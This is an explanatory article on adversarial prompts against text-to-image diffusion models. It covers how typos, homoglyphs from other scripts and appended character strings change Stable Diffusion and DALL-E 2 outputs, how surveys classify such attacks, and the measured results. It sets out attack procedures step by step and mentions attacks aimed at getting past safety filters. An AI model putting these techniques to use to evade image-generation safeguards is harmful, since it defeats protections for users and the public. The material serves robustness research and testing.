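# Adversarial prompts against text-to-image diffusion models at character, word and sentence level

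## How a prompt becomes an image, and where a small change can enter

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network system that generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, using the prompt to guide the result. The best-known example is Stability AI's Stable Diffusion. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), credits it with over 12 billion images, about 80% of the AI images then on the internet. Its weights are public, so researchers can inspect every stage of the process.

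An adversarial prompt is one that someone has altered so that the model's images no longer match the original prompt, or so that they show content an attacker chose. The original is called the clean prompt. Changing a single letter is sometimes enough because of how the model processes text.

Stable Diffusion has three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. A denoising network, called a U-Net, removes noise step by step, guided by those numbers. An autoencoder converts between pixels and the latent, the compressed representation in which the denoising happens. The prompt can affect the picture only through the text encoder, because the denoising network never receives letters or words.

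### From letters to vectors

Before the prompt reaches the encoder, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Words that often appear alongside images have their own tokens, as *The Market in the Model* (2026) explains, and the tokenizer breaks everything else into fragments. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) gives the example of "sombrero", which becomes "som" and "brero" in Stable Diffusion. Each token is represented by a number, its index in a fixed vocabulary.

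The encoder in older versions of Stable Diffusion comes from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to place matching images and texts close together. It accepts exactly 77 tokens. In an example from *STEDiff* (2026), the prompt "a man riding a bicycle" becomes a start token, five word tokens, and end tokens that pad the remaining 71 places. The encoder outputs a vector, typically of 768 numbers, for each token, and the denoising network uses all 77 vectors, including those for the padding, according to *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023).

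CLIP's text encoder works from left to right, so each word's vector depends only on that word and what comes before it. In a prompt that begins "a man riding", the vector for "riding" is unaffected by anything that follows. The end tokens depend on the whole prompt and carry much of its meaning. *Follow the Flow* (2025) generated images from the end token alone in SDXL-Turbo, a fast CLIP-based relative of Stable Diffusion, and 62% of the images matched the prompt, compared with 73% when it used the full prompt. Changing the first word of a prompt therefore alters every vector after it. A string added at the very end doesn't alter the vectors of the original words, but it can still damage the image because it affects the end tokens.

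### What a wrong letter does

The tokenizer has no notion of a near miss. If a misspelled word is missing from the vocabulary, the tokenizer assembles it from whatever pieces fit, and those pieces may have nothing to do with the intended word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives a clear set of cases for the word "development", which is a single token when spelled correctly:

| Typed word | Error | Tokens |
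|---|---|---|
| development | none | development |
| develoment | one letter missing | de / vel / oment |
| develfopment | one letter added | dev / elf / op / ment |
| develpoment | two letters swapped | de / vel / p / oment |

The second error produces "elf", a token with its own meaning. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) has a similar case, in which "youneg", a typo for "young", becomes "you" and "neg". Both examples come from the tokenizers of language models, whose vocabularies differ from CLIP's, so the exact fragments in Stable Diffusion would probably be different, but the mechanism is the same. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) describes the text encoders of Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and Google's Imagen as "character-blind" because they work on subword tokens and get no direct information about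 the letters inside them.

So "development" and "develoment", which differ by one letter, may have no token in common. The encoder looks up a separate starting vector for each fragment, and the vector for "vel" need not resemble the one for "development". The extra fragments also shift every later word by one or more positions. Look-alike letters also make the software receive something different from what a person sees. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) points out that the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A look identical in most fonts but have three different Unicode numbers, so a computer treats them as different characters.

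A typo need not ruin the picture, because the encoder combines the fragments with their neighbours and may recover the meaning from context. The fragmentation is also modest on average. Across 110 short prompts with one typo each, *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) measured only 1.08 times as many tokens as in the clean versions, again with a language model's tokenizer. Context seems to matter a good deal. *CAHS-Attack* (2025), which searches for the most damaging characters to change, lowered its measure of text similarity to 18.5% on short prompts but only to 32.8% on long ones, and attributes the difference to the redundancy of longer descriptions.

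### How the vectors steer the picture

The denoising network takes in the text vectors through a mechanism called cross-attention. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The queries, Q, come from the half-finished image, while the keys, K, and values, V, come from the text vectors. The scaling constant d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. At each location in the image, the network compares the query with the keys of all 77 tokens, and the softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one. The location then receives the weighted average of the token values. In a picture of a man on a bicycle, the patches where the wheels are forming should draw heavily on the token "bicycle". An altered token does harm by changing both which patches draw on it and what they receive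 from it. *Attend-and-Excite* found that when a word spans several tokens, one usually dominates, as "brero" does in "sombrero".

Cross-attention on its own gives the prompt a fairly loose grip on the image, so Stable Diffusion adds classifier-free guidance. At every step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

ε̃(zₜ, c, t) = ε(zₜ, ∅, t) + α · [ε(zₜ, c, t) − ε(zₜ, ∅, t)]

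Here zₜ is the noisy latent at step t, c is the set of text vectors, and ∅ is an empty prompt. ε is the network's noise prediction, ε̃ is the prediction the model actually uses, and α is the guidance scale, a number above 1 that the user can set.

An example with invented numbers shows how guidance amplifies the effect of an altered prompt. Suppose that at one point in the latent the network predicts 0.20 without a prompt and 0.30 with the clean prompt. With α = 7.5, the guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. If an altered prompt lowers the second prediction to 0.26, the guided value drops to 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.06 = 0.65. The shift of 0.04 becomes a shift of 0.30 because guidance multiplies whatever the prompt contributes, including its errors. The model repeats this calculation at every step, and each later step starts from a latent that the previous step has already shifted.

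### The random start

Before any denoising, the latent is pure Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, even when the prompt is identical. Some samplers, the procedures that carry out the denoising, also add fresh noise at each step (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024, *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*). A prompt therefore defines a distribution over images, from which each run draws one.

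A seed is the number that initialises the random-number generator, making the draw repeatable. The same model, prompt, settings and seed should produce the same image. For this reason, *DiffusionDB* (2022), a public collection of 14 million Stable Diffusion images from 1.8 million different prompts, records the seed, guidance scale, number of steps, sampler and image size.

Two images from different seeds will differ whether or not the prompt changed, so even a striking before-and-after pair proves little unless both images use the same seed. A matched pair is still only one sample from each prompt's distribution of possible images. Struppek and colleagues used matching seeds for their Stable Diffusion comparisons. They could not do so for DALL·E 2, whose interface at the time offered no way to set a seed, and they said this limited how reliably they could measure the effect in that model.

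### Cosine similarity and the CLIP score

Studies of altered prompts need a number for how far apart two texts are, or how badly an image fits a text. Nearly all of them start from cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which means: multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths. Take u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3). The products add up to 12 + 12 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Against w = (−4, 3) the sum is −12 + 12 = 0, and so is the similarity. The measure runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction, so doubling a vector changes nothing.

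Cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of two prompts estimates how close the prompts are in meaning, as CLIP represents it. The same measure between the CLIP vectors of an image and a text gives the CLIP score. To judge an attack, researchers feed the model the adversarial prompt and score the resulting images against the *clean* prompt. A low score means the images have drifted from what the user originally wanted.

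Papers report the same quantity on three scales. Some give the raw cosine, and others, such as *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024), multiply it by 100. The original metric, from *CLIPScore* (2021), multiplies it by 2.5 to spread the values more evenly between zero and one. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) points out that this factor is why some papers report scores near 0.3 and others near 0.75 for images of about the same quality.

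The table compares the three scales using results from an early attack. In *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023) added five characters to each of 20 simple prompts and generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first column of numbers gives their averages, and the other two are conversions.

| What the model received | Raw cosine | × 100 | × 2.5 |
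|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0.277 | 27.7 | 0.69 |
| Clean prompt plus five random characters | 0.271 | 27.1 | 0.68 |
| Clean prompt plus five characters from a genetic search | 0.203 | 20.3 | 0.51 |

A score of 0.277 is normal for an image that fits its prompt, because raw cosine similarities between images and texts in CLIP rarely get much above 0.4. On that scale, the fall to 0.203 is large.

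### Attacks and ordinary mistakes

The second and third rows of that table show the difference between an accidental change and an attack. Five random characters had almost no effect on average, while five characters that an algorithm selected by checking many candidates against the text encoder had a large effect.

Researchers disagree about whether accidental changes should count as adversarial. *RT2I-Bench*, a recent benchmark, reserves the term for "carefully crafted input manipulations". *ProTIP* also includes benign human mistakes, and counts an alteration as adversarial if the altered prompt produces a different distribution of images from the clean one. It alters words at random, as in "A white daog plays with a red ball on the green grass", and estimates how often the images stay as they should be.

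Many studies fall in between. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023) uses only errors that people might plausibly make, such as "A rde ball on green grass under a blue skky", along with look-alike letters and words that sound alike. But a search algorithm picks which errors to make and where. People don't choose their typos this way, so a high success rate shows only how bad a typo can be. Random errors are the better test of how often a careless typist will make a bad one.

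Some evidence on everyday errors comes from image search, where CLIP does a related job. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) altered 190 search queries over roughly a million video frames and compared the rankings before and after. Even adding a full stop to the end of a query changed the results. But small errors like this disturbed the rankings less than synonyms and paraphrases did, which suggests that ordinary typos are a real but fairly mild problem for CLIP. Most of the models they tested ignore case, so a typo that only changes capitalization should not affect them.

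A small edit can change what a prompt means. *ProTIP* gives the example of "a red ball" and "a red bell", which differ by one letter. A model that draws a bell for the second prompt has followed it correctly, so the result should not count as a successful attack, even though the image no longer matches the original prompt. *ProTIP* therefore admits an altered prompt only if its CLIP text vector stays close enough to the original's.

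### Which encoders the evidence covers

The process described so far, in which CLIP alone supplies the text vectors, applies to older models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has one CLIP text encoder, and its larger successor SDXL has two (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025, *Robustness in Both Domains*). Newer systems add or substitute encoders trained on text alone. According to *oboro* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine CLIP with T5, a Google text model that handles syntax and spatial relations better, and Lumina-Image 2.0 uses Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Google's Imagen already used T5 in 2022. T5 and Gemma also split text into subword tokens, so a misspelled word can still break into several pieces, though these encoders may or may not handle the pieces better than CLIP does.

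Most published attacks were tested on older models. Zhuang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Struppek and colleagues used version 1.5 and DALL·E 2. All but one of the robustness studies tabulated in *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* include Stable Diffusion among their targets. Researchers kept using these models after newer ones overtook them. In 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran their image-generation tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and *CAHS-Attack*, from November of that year, builds its search around CLIP. Most published success rates therefore describe CLIP-based models, and new tests are needed to know whether they hold for FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.

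## How the literature classifies attacks

Success rates also depend on the type of attack, and researchers classify attacks in different ways. The most detailed scheme for text prompts comes from the 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which covers papers from the main machine-learning and security conferences, plus selected preprints from before June 2024. They classify attacks by the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the model, and the unit of text the attacker changes.

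An untargeted attack alters a clean prompt so that the picture no longer shows what it should, without aiming for any particular picture instead. A targeted attack, as the literature uses the term, gets forbidden content out of a model despite its safeguards. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. A black-box attacker can only submit prompts and look at the results.

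The literature classifies attacks by whether they change a prompt's characters, words or sentences. A change counts as an attack only if it makes the model generate incorrect images. If the original prompt is "a white cat on a windowsill", then "a whtie cat on a windowsill" is a character-level change, because it rearranges letters inside a word. Inserting, replacing or deleting a whole word is a word-level change, as in "a white cat on a wooden windowsill". Rewriting the prompt as "on the windowsill sits a cat with white fur" is a sentence-level change.

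Going by the survey's descriptions, only one of the 17 automated attacks it covers works on characters, while eight work on words and eight on the whole prompt. The character-level attack, which Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023), uses typos, look-alike letters and sound-alike words.

That tally depends on correcting an apparent error in the survey. The second version of its preprint still counts a study of safeguards by Ma and colleagues as both word-level and sentence-level in the same paragraph. The sentence-level entry was probably meant to be a paper by Mehrabi and colleagues, which is next to Ma's in the reference list and whose attack the paragraph later discusses as sentence-level.

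The tally also leaves out some character-level work. Struppek and colleagues inserted their look-alike letters by hand. A survey by Truong and colleagues from the same year includes a second automated attack, CharGrad, which makes changes such as "brown" to "br0wn". *CAHS-Attack* followed in 2025. Character-level attacks are a little less rare than the tally indicates, but they were still a minority in 2024. Only two of the nine prompt attacks that Truong and colleagues tabulate change letters inside words.

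### Where the three units come from

The three levels are older than today's image generators. Zhang and colleagues took them from surveys of attacks on language-processing systems, where the usual target was a text classifier, a program that labels a message as spam or a review as positive. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) describes the same three levels and adds "inter-level" attacks, which combine them. It links the levels to how developers train classifiers, since some models learn from characters and others from words.

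Two early attacks on text classifiers worked at the character level. HotFlip, a white-box attack on a classifier that read text one character at a time, used the classifier's gradients to choose which letter to change. DeepWordBug worked without access to the model's internals. It ranked the words by their effect on the classifier's output, then swapped, replaced, deleted or inserted letters in the most important ones. Gao and colleagues follow the same two steps with an image generator. They leave out each word in turn to see how much the images change, then misspell the words that matter most.

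The levels changed meaning when researchers applied them to image generators. The model HotFlip attacked received the changed letter directly, but CLIP receives only tokens. For CLIP, "character-level" therefore describes the attacker's edit to the prompt, which can change the model's input as much as replacing a word would.

The sentence-level class changed even more. For Alsmadi and colleagues, a sentence-level attack adds, deletes or paraphrases certain sentences. This definition suits a product review or a news story, where the rest of the text can stay the same. An image prompt is often a single sentence or phrase, so attacking the sentence usually means attacking the whole prompt. This helps explain why the class has become so broad.

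Gao and colleagues put attacks that combine levels in a fourth class, "multi-level", and *ProTIP* (2024) uses the same four levels. Zhang and colleagues use only three, which leaves no clear place for a prompt with both a typo and an extra word. Even a single edit can belong to two levels. For example, one of the sound-alike changes in Gao and colleagues' paper turns "a red ball" into "a read ball", which adds only one letter but produces a different English word.

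Researchers also disagree about which level is hardest to notice. Zhang and colleagues see the shortage of character-level attacks as a sign that most attacks are still easy to spot. Yu and Rieser (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog*, take nearly the opposite view. They used word-level changes to attack systems that answer questions about a picture, because these changes seemed the subtlest. They argue that a spell checker often catches altered letters and that it is hard to paraphrase a whole sentence without changing its meaning, while a well-chosen synonym can pass unnoticed.

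The two sides describe different word-level attacks. Yu and Rieser replaced words with near-synonyms, while many of the word-level attacks in Zhang and colleagues' survey add words that don't belong in the sentence. How noticeable a change is depends at least as much on which word or letter the attacker picks as on the level of the attack.

### One attack under several labels

Other surveys classify attacks differently. Truong and colleagues first divide them by the input the attacker alters: the prompt, an image the user wants to edit, or the images used to fine-tune a model. They also record the access an attack needs and any extra model that guides the search, but they don't classify prompt attacks by unit of text.

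The more recent survey *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) sorts threats to diffusion models into six areas: privacy, robustness, safety, fairness, copyright and truthfulness. It puts adversarial attacks under robustness, defining them as meant to produce an incorrect result, and jailbreaks under safety, defining them as meant to produce unsafe content.

The table shows how the three surveys label the same attacks. A dash means the survey omits the attack or does not classify it in that way. SAGE is an automated search for prompts that make an image generator fail. The object-swapping attack, from *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, adds text to the end of a prompt so that one object replaces another in the picture.

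| Attack and property | Zhang and colleagues | Truong and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-character string: unit | word-level | – | five-character change |
| Five-character string: access | white-box | white-box | gray-box |
| Five-character string: goal | untargeted | untargeted or targeted | untargeted or targeted |
| SAGE: access | – | white-box | black-box |
| Object-swapping attack: purpose | getting past safeguards | – | causing a wrong image |

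Zhuang and colleagues, who devised the five-character string, describe the attack as a five-character change. Zhang and colleagues call it word-level because the string is separate from the other words, like a new word. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who compares only attacks labelled "character-level" would miss this one.

Papers differ more seriously in how they label the attacker's access. Zhuang and colleagues call their attack "query-free" because the search never runs the image generator. It compares the text vectors of candidate prompts with those of the clean prompt to find a string that moves them far apart. This requires only the text encoder, but the search may have to run it many times.

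Zhang et al. and Truong et al. call the attack white-box, presumably because the attacker has access to part of the model. Wei et al. call it gray-box and list its need for the CLIP text encoder as a limitation. But the attack doesn't fit their own definition of gray-box, in which the attacker reads the U-Net's intermediate outputs during denoising, because the search for the five-character string never runs the U-Net.

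White-box attacks also differ in how much computation they need. The other white-box untargeted attack in Zhang and colleagues' survey is ATM, by Du and colleagues. It tries to make an image classifier give the picture a different label, so its search has to involve the whole image generator, which takes a lot of computation. The five-character attack needs only the text encoder, which for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a public CLIP model. Someone could prepare strings without running the image generator, then try them on any system that seems to use the same encoder.

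The two labels for SAGE are harder to reconcile. Truong and colleagues describe an attack that chooses its prompts by gradient descent, guided by an image classifier, which fits their white-box label. Wei and colleagues list it as black-box, yet mention vanishing gradients among its limitations. Truong and colleagues also contradict themselves on an attack called RIATIG, which they mark as white-box in their table but describe in their text as working without access to the model's parameters. The surveys' access labels are therefore worth checking against the original papers.

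### Two meanings of "targeted"

Alsmadi and colleagues define a targeted attack on a text classifier as one that produces a particular wrong output. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. For an image generator, the equivalent of a targeted attack must add or remove particular content.

Truong and colleagues use "targeted" in this sense for two attacks whose examples involve no forbidden content. They describe the targeted version of the five-character attack as trying to remove the dog from "A photo of a cat and a dog". The other attack adds words to an unrelated prompt until the model draws a chosen kind of object, such as a cat.

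Zhang and colleagues define a targeted attack as one that both gets past a safeguard and produces the chosen content. An attack that removes a dog from an image has no obvious place in this classification, and they list Zhuang and colleagues' work only under untargeted attacks. They place the object-swapping attack among attacks on safeguards, although Wei and colleagues treat it as a robustness problem. *Responsible Diffusion* does not fully separate the two categories either, since its robustness section includes AdvI2I, an attack meant to produce unsafe images.

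The older meaning of "targeted" is more useful for testing because it separates whether the attacker wants a particular result from whether a safeguard stands in the way. A tester who removes a dog from a picture can call the attack targeted without implying that it got past a filter.

Researchers measure success differently for untargeted and targeted attacks. A low CLIP score between the generated images and the clean prompt indicates success only for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues describe comparing the images with the prompt for the content the attacker wants, and a high score indicates success.

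Targeted and untargeted success rates can differ even on the same images. Suppose an altered version of "a photo of a cat and a dog" produces 100 images. Both animals appear in 50, only the dog is missing in 30, and both are missing in 20. An untargeted attack has succeeded in 50% of the images. A targeted attack meant to remove the dog has also succeeded in 50% if only the dog's absence counts, but in 30% if the cat must remain. To interpret a published success rate, the reader needs to know which of these rules the researchers used.

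### Readability within each level

Zhang and colleagues' survey classes eight attacks as sentence-level because the attacker is free to change the entire prompt. All eight are aimed at safeguards. Five produce ungrammatical text, in most cases little more than a string of unrelated words. The other three use a large language model to write fluent prompts.

Word-level attacks vary just as much in how noticeable they are, even when they change the same part of the prompt. Truong and colleagues give two examples in which the attacker adds words at the end. In "A combination lock secures the entrance to a secret chamber fowl neuroscience", the last two words clearly don't belong. "A photo of a cat tracking bears" is ordinary English but can make the model draw bears instead of a cat.

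Character-level attacks vary in how easily a reader notices them. Swapping a Latin letter for a Cyrillic lookalike may make no visible difference on the screen, while a jumbled keyword is obvious to anyone who reads the prompt. Testers therefore need to record how noticeable an attack is separately from the level of text it changes.

### What to record about an attack

Because the labels vary so much, a tester should record the facts behind them. Six are enough to compare most attacks: the goal, the attacker's access, the unit of text, the edit budget (how much the attacker changed, or was allowed to change), the readability of the result, and the number of queries. The table lists them for two attacks. The averages for the typo attack come from 100 captions in the SBU Corpus, a collection of captioned photographs, and are for one of the two search objectives that Gao and colleagues used.

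| Fact to record | Typo attack (Gao and colleagues) | Five-character string (Zhuang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | any wrong image | any wrong image, or removal of a chosen object |
| Access | generated images only | text encoder |
| Unit | letters inside the most influential words | a string at the end of the prompt |
| Edit budget | 2.97 single-character edits on average, in captions of about 12 words | five characters, plus a space |
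| Readability | looks like careless typing | ends in a visible nonsense string |
| Queries | 21.19 on average | none to the image generator during the search |

Studies measure the edit budget in different units, so any figure for it needs a unit. Gao and colleagues report edit distance. Yu and Rieser report the share of words changed, which was about 17% for questions averaging 6.2 words, or roughly one word per question.

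The same prompt can score very differently on these measures. In "A white dog plays with a red ball on the green grass", changing "dog" to "daog" alters one word in twelve and has an edit distance of one. Changing "dog" to "cat" also alters one word in twelve, with an edit distance of three, but the prompt then describes a different animal.

The record should state how readability was judged. Yu and Rieser asked people to rate the fluency and grammar of the altered questions and to judge whether the meaning had stayed the same. A language model's perplexity score is an easier substitute for the fluency rating. If nobody measured readability, the record should at least include a few complete adversarial prompts so that readers can judge it.

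Gao and colleagues count one query each time the model generates images for a text, regardless of how many images it generates. Ranking the words takes about one query per word, and they subtract these queries to get what they call "true query times". For the SBU captions, this lowers the count from 21.19 to about 9.5, but the attacker still has to make all 21 queries.

Gao and colleagues needed about three days on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to attack a set of 100 prompts with one type of error and one search objective. That is roughly 43 minutes per prompt.

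Yu and Rieser compared two attacks that replace words, TextFooler and BertAttack. TextFooler usually reduced the systems' accuracy more, but it needed about 20 queries per question, compared with 5.2 for BertAttack. Someone with a limited number of queries might reasonably choose BertAttack, so success rates and query counts should be considered together.

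## Changing characters and adding short strings

Most small changes to a prompt do little harm, so an attacker who can change or add only a few characters has to search for edits that work. Some attacks edit characters inside the words that name the picture's content, while others add a short string to the end of the prompt. On current evidence, edits inside the words do more damage, especially in long prompts.

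### Finding a word to misspell

The search in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* needs nothing from the image generator except its pictures. It starts from a clean prompt, such as "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky", and one kind of error: typos, look-alike characters or sound-alike spellings. It then follows these steps:

1. Generate a batch of images from the clean prompt.
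2. Delete one word, generate a batch from the remaining text, and measure how far the two batches differ. Repeat this for every word, and rank the words by the size of the difference.
3. Take the top-ranked word, choose one of its characters at random, and apply a random edit of the chosen kind. Do this five times to get five candidate prompts.
4. Generate a batch from each candidate and keep the one whose images differ most from the clean ones.
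5. Stop if the difference has passed a preset threshold. Otherwise move on to the next word in the ranking, up to a fixed number of steps.

Deleting "ball" would presumably change the pictures far more than deleting "a", so the search would edit "ball" first. Gao and colleagues mainly compare batches using either a t-test on CLIP scores or a distance between image features.

This search is fairly crude. It ranks the words once, tries only five edits per word, and never undoes an edit. It also assumes that the word that matters most when removed also matters most when misspelled. A more thorough search might well find more damaging typos.

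For typos, the search picks from seven operations. The table applies each of them to the word "green".

| Operation | Example | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a character | gren | 1 |
| Insert a character | greten | 1 |
| Replace a character | grden | 1 |
| Swap two characters | geren | 2 |
| Add a space | gr een | 1 |
| Change the case | grEen | 1 |
| Repeat a character | grreen | 1 |

A look-alike edit replaces a character with one of similar shape, as in "A rêd ball 0n green grass under a blue sky", where a zero replaces the "o". A sound-alike edit respells a word to sound much the same, as in "A read ball on green grass under a blue SKY".

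Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The typo version of the prompt, "A rde ball on green grass under a blue skky", has an edit distance of three from the original. Turning "red" into "rde" takes two substitutions, because swapping two letters doesn't count as a single edit, and turning "sky" into "skky" takes one insertion.

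The look-alike version has a distance of two, and the sound-alike version has a distance of four. Those four edits are one inserted letter in "read" and three substitutions in "SKY", because capital and lowercase letters count as different characters. Many CLIP models ignore case, so the three edits in "SKY" may have no effect.

### How much the misspellings changed the images

Gao and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion in 2023 with 100 prompts from each of four collections. ChatGPT generated one collection, image-captioning models generated the LAION-COCO captions, and the other two were DiffusionDB and the SBU Corpus. The table shows averages for the t-test version of the search, with CLIP scores multiplied by 100.

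| Prompts and clean score | Error | Edit distance | Score after attack | Drop | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 27.61 | typo | 2.92 | 23.21 | 4.40 | 19.43 |
| | look-alike | 2.27 | 23.09 | 4.52 | 18.63 |
| | sound-alike | 5.38 | 22.67 | 4.94 | 17.78 |
| DiffusionDB, 29.17 | typo | 2.29 | 22.70 | 6.47 | 17.25 |
| | look-alike | 1.81 | 22.71 | 6.46 | 16.30 |
| | sound-alike | 5.04 | 22.91 | 6.26 | 16.27 |
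| LAION-COCO, 27.54 | typo | 2.08 | 21.73 | 5.81 | 14.77 |
| | look-alike | 1.85 | 21.32 | 6.22 | 15.11 |
| | sound-alike | 5.04 | 21.76 | 5.78 | 16.15 |
| SBU Corpus, 24.99 | typo | 2.97 | 19.65 | 5.34 | 21.19 |
| | look-alike | 2.42 | 19.01 | 5.98 | 20.54 |
| | sound-alike | 5.85 | 18.86 | 6.13 | 19.92 |

On LAION-COCO, replacing fewer than two characters per caption with look-alikes lowered the score by more than a fifth, from 27.54 to 21.32. Sound-alike spellings had about the same effect but took two to three times as many character edits.

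The version that compares image features made smaller changes and did less damage. It used 1.15 to 1.91 edits for typos and look-alikes, and lowered the score by 2.7 to 4.5 points. Sound-alikes needed about four edits and lowered the score by only 1.5 to 2.5 points. The two versions stop at different thresholds, so these figures don't show which search is better.

In Gao and colleagues' tests, CLIP scores dropped most on DiffusionDB and least on the ChatGPT prompts, which conflicts with their claim that the ChatGPT and LAION-COCO prompts are the most vulnerable. Their human judges, however, found the fewest successful attacks on DiffusionDB.

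The query counts also don't quite fit the published procedure. The LAION-COCO captions average about nine words, which leaves roughly six queries for the look-alike edits, enough for 1.2 words at five tries each. But the average caption had 1.85 changed characters, so the software probably changed more than one character in some words.

Two further checks suggest that the search matters more than the errors. In one, Gao and colleagues raised the share of altered words step by step from none to all. When both methods had altered every word in the SBU captions, random edits did less damage than edits the search had picked from five candidates. The difference must therefore come from the choice of edit rather than the choice of word.

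In the other check, they manually misspelled the words that seemed most important. Many of these prompts still gave correct images, although the paper doesn't report how many.

In 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues found the same weakness in SDXL, a larger successor to the first versions of Stable Diffusion, by changing one or two characters per caption. Their search method, Charmer, chose the edit that moved the text vectors furthest from those of the original caption, averaged over SDXL's two encoders. They barred any edit that created a new English word, such as changing "red" to "read". When two characters were changed, SDXL drew completely different pictures for two of the first five captions in a standard test set. Five captions are too few to estimate how often the attack succeeds.

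Unoptimised errors seem to matter much less. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) applied a range of ready-made alterations to image descriptions and compared CLIP scores before and after. FLUX-1.1-Pro's score fell from 32.05 to 32.00. Most models' scores fell slightly, while some held steady or improved. This doesn't show that FLUX resists attacks, because five random characters barely affected Stable Diffusion 1.4 either. A fair comparison would require searching for effective alterations against FLUX itself.

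### Letters from other scripts

The look-alikes in "rêd" and "0n" are easy to spot, unlike many of the letters that Struppek and colleagues took from other writing systems. The effect of such a letter depends on its position in the prompt.

Replacing a letter in an object's name with one from another script can remove the object from the image. When the researchers replaced the B of "Ben" in "Big Ben in the rain" with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape, DALL-E 2 drew rainy places with no clock tower. They report that this worked for every object they tried. Names of several words needed a replacement in each word, such as the N and Y in "New York".

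Putting a foreign letter in a minor word such as "a" or "of" keeps the subject of the image but can change the culture depicted. When the prompt "A city in bright sunshine" began with a Greek capital A, DALL-E 2 drew cities with traditional Greek architecture, two of which resembled Athens. When it began with the Scandinavian letter Å, the model drew cities by the water.

To measure this shift, Struppek and colleagues wrote ten prompts about people, ten about buildings and ten about other things that vary by culture, such as food and clothing. Each prompt has a slot for an adjective, marked # in "A small # town". They generated ten images per prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the slot empty, then ten more from the same seeds with a foreign letter in the slot.

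A separate CLIP model compared both sets with a version of the prompt that names the culture, such as "A small Greek town". The resulting measure, which they call relative bias, is the average over all images of

(s₁ − s₀) / s₀

where s₀ is the similarity of the image made without the foreign letter and s₁ that of the image made with it. If the similarity rises from 0.20 to 0.26, for instance, the relative bias is 30%.

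They tested five characters that resemble the letter "o". The Greek letter mainly affected buildings, while the Korean and African letters most strongly affected the appearance of people. The Arabic letter affected all three groups of prompts, and the Cyrillic letter had a weaker but noticeable effect. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the effects were generally smaller and almost vanished for the Cyrillic and African letters. The Korean letter, however, had a stronger effect.

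The edit measured here differs slightly from the one in the city example. It adds a lone "o" between two words, which a careful reader would notice, whereas a Greek A in place of a Latin A is almost invisible. The charts therefore show how strongly CLIP-based models react to a foreign letter, but not how well a hidden one works.

Struppek and colleagues also tested the text encoder by itself, using a method from psychology and language research for detecting associations. They checked whether CLIP places Greek letters closer to words like "Athens" and "Hellenic", and Latin letters closer to words like "Washington" and "American". The effect size is the gap between the two groups of words, measured in standard deviations, and it cannot exceed 2.

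| Script | Effect size, CLIP | Effect size, multilingual CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.11 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | −0.46 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | −0.24 |
| Korean | 1.61 | −0.23 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.40 |

All five effects were statistically significant for the standard CLIP encoder, but none were significant for a version trained on about a hundred languages. Training on plenty of Greek text may weaken an encoder's association between a single Greek letter and Greece. The comparison covers only text vectors, so it doesn't show how an image generator with the multilingual encoder would behave.

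Long prompts weaken the effect, sometimes until it is no longer visible, but adding more foreign letters can partly restore it. Explicit details such as a hair colour can also suppress the effect.

### Choosing letters by their shape

Swapping letters by hand is slow, and Unicode, the standard list of computer characters, has nearly 150,000 to choose from. *Character As Pixels* (Kou, Pei and colleagues, 2023) introduced CharGrad, an attack that automates the choice. It changes one chosen part of the picture, such as the colour of the dogs in a prompt about brown dogs, and is designed to leave the rest unchanged.

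CharGrad also measures how visible an edit is, which edit distance cannot do. A Cyrillic B and a Z both have an edit distance of one from a Latin B, but only the Z is obvious. For two characters, Kou and colleagues define the pixel difference as

D = 1 − (pixels that both characters cover) / (pixels that either character covers)

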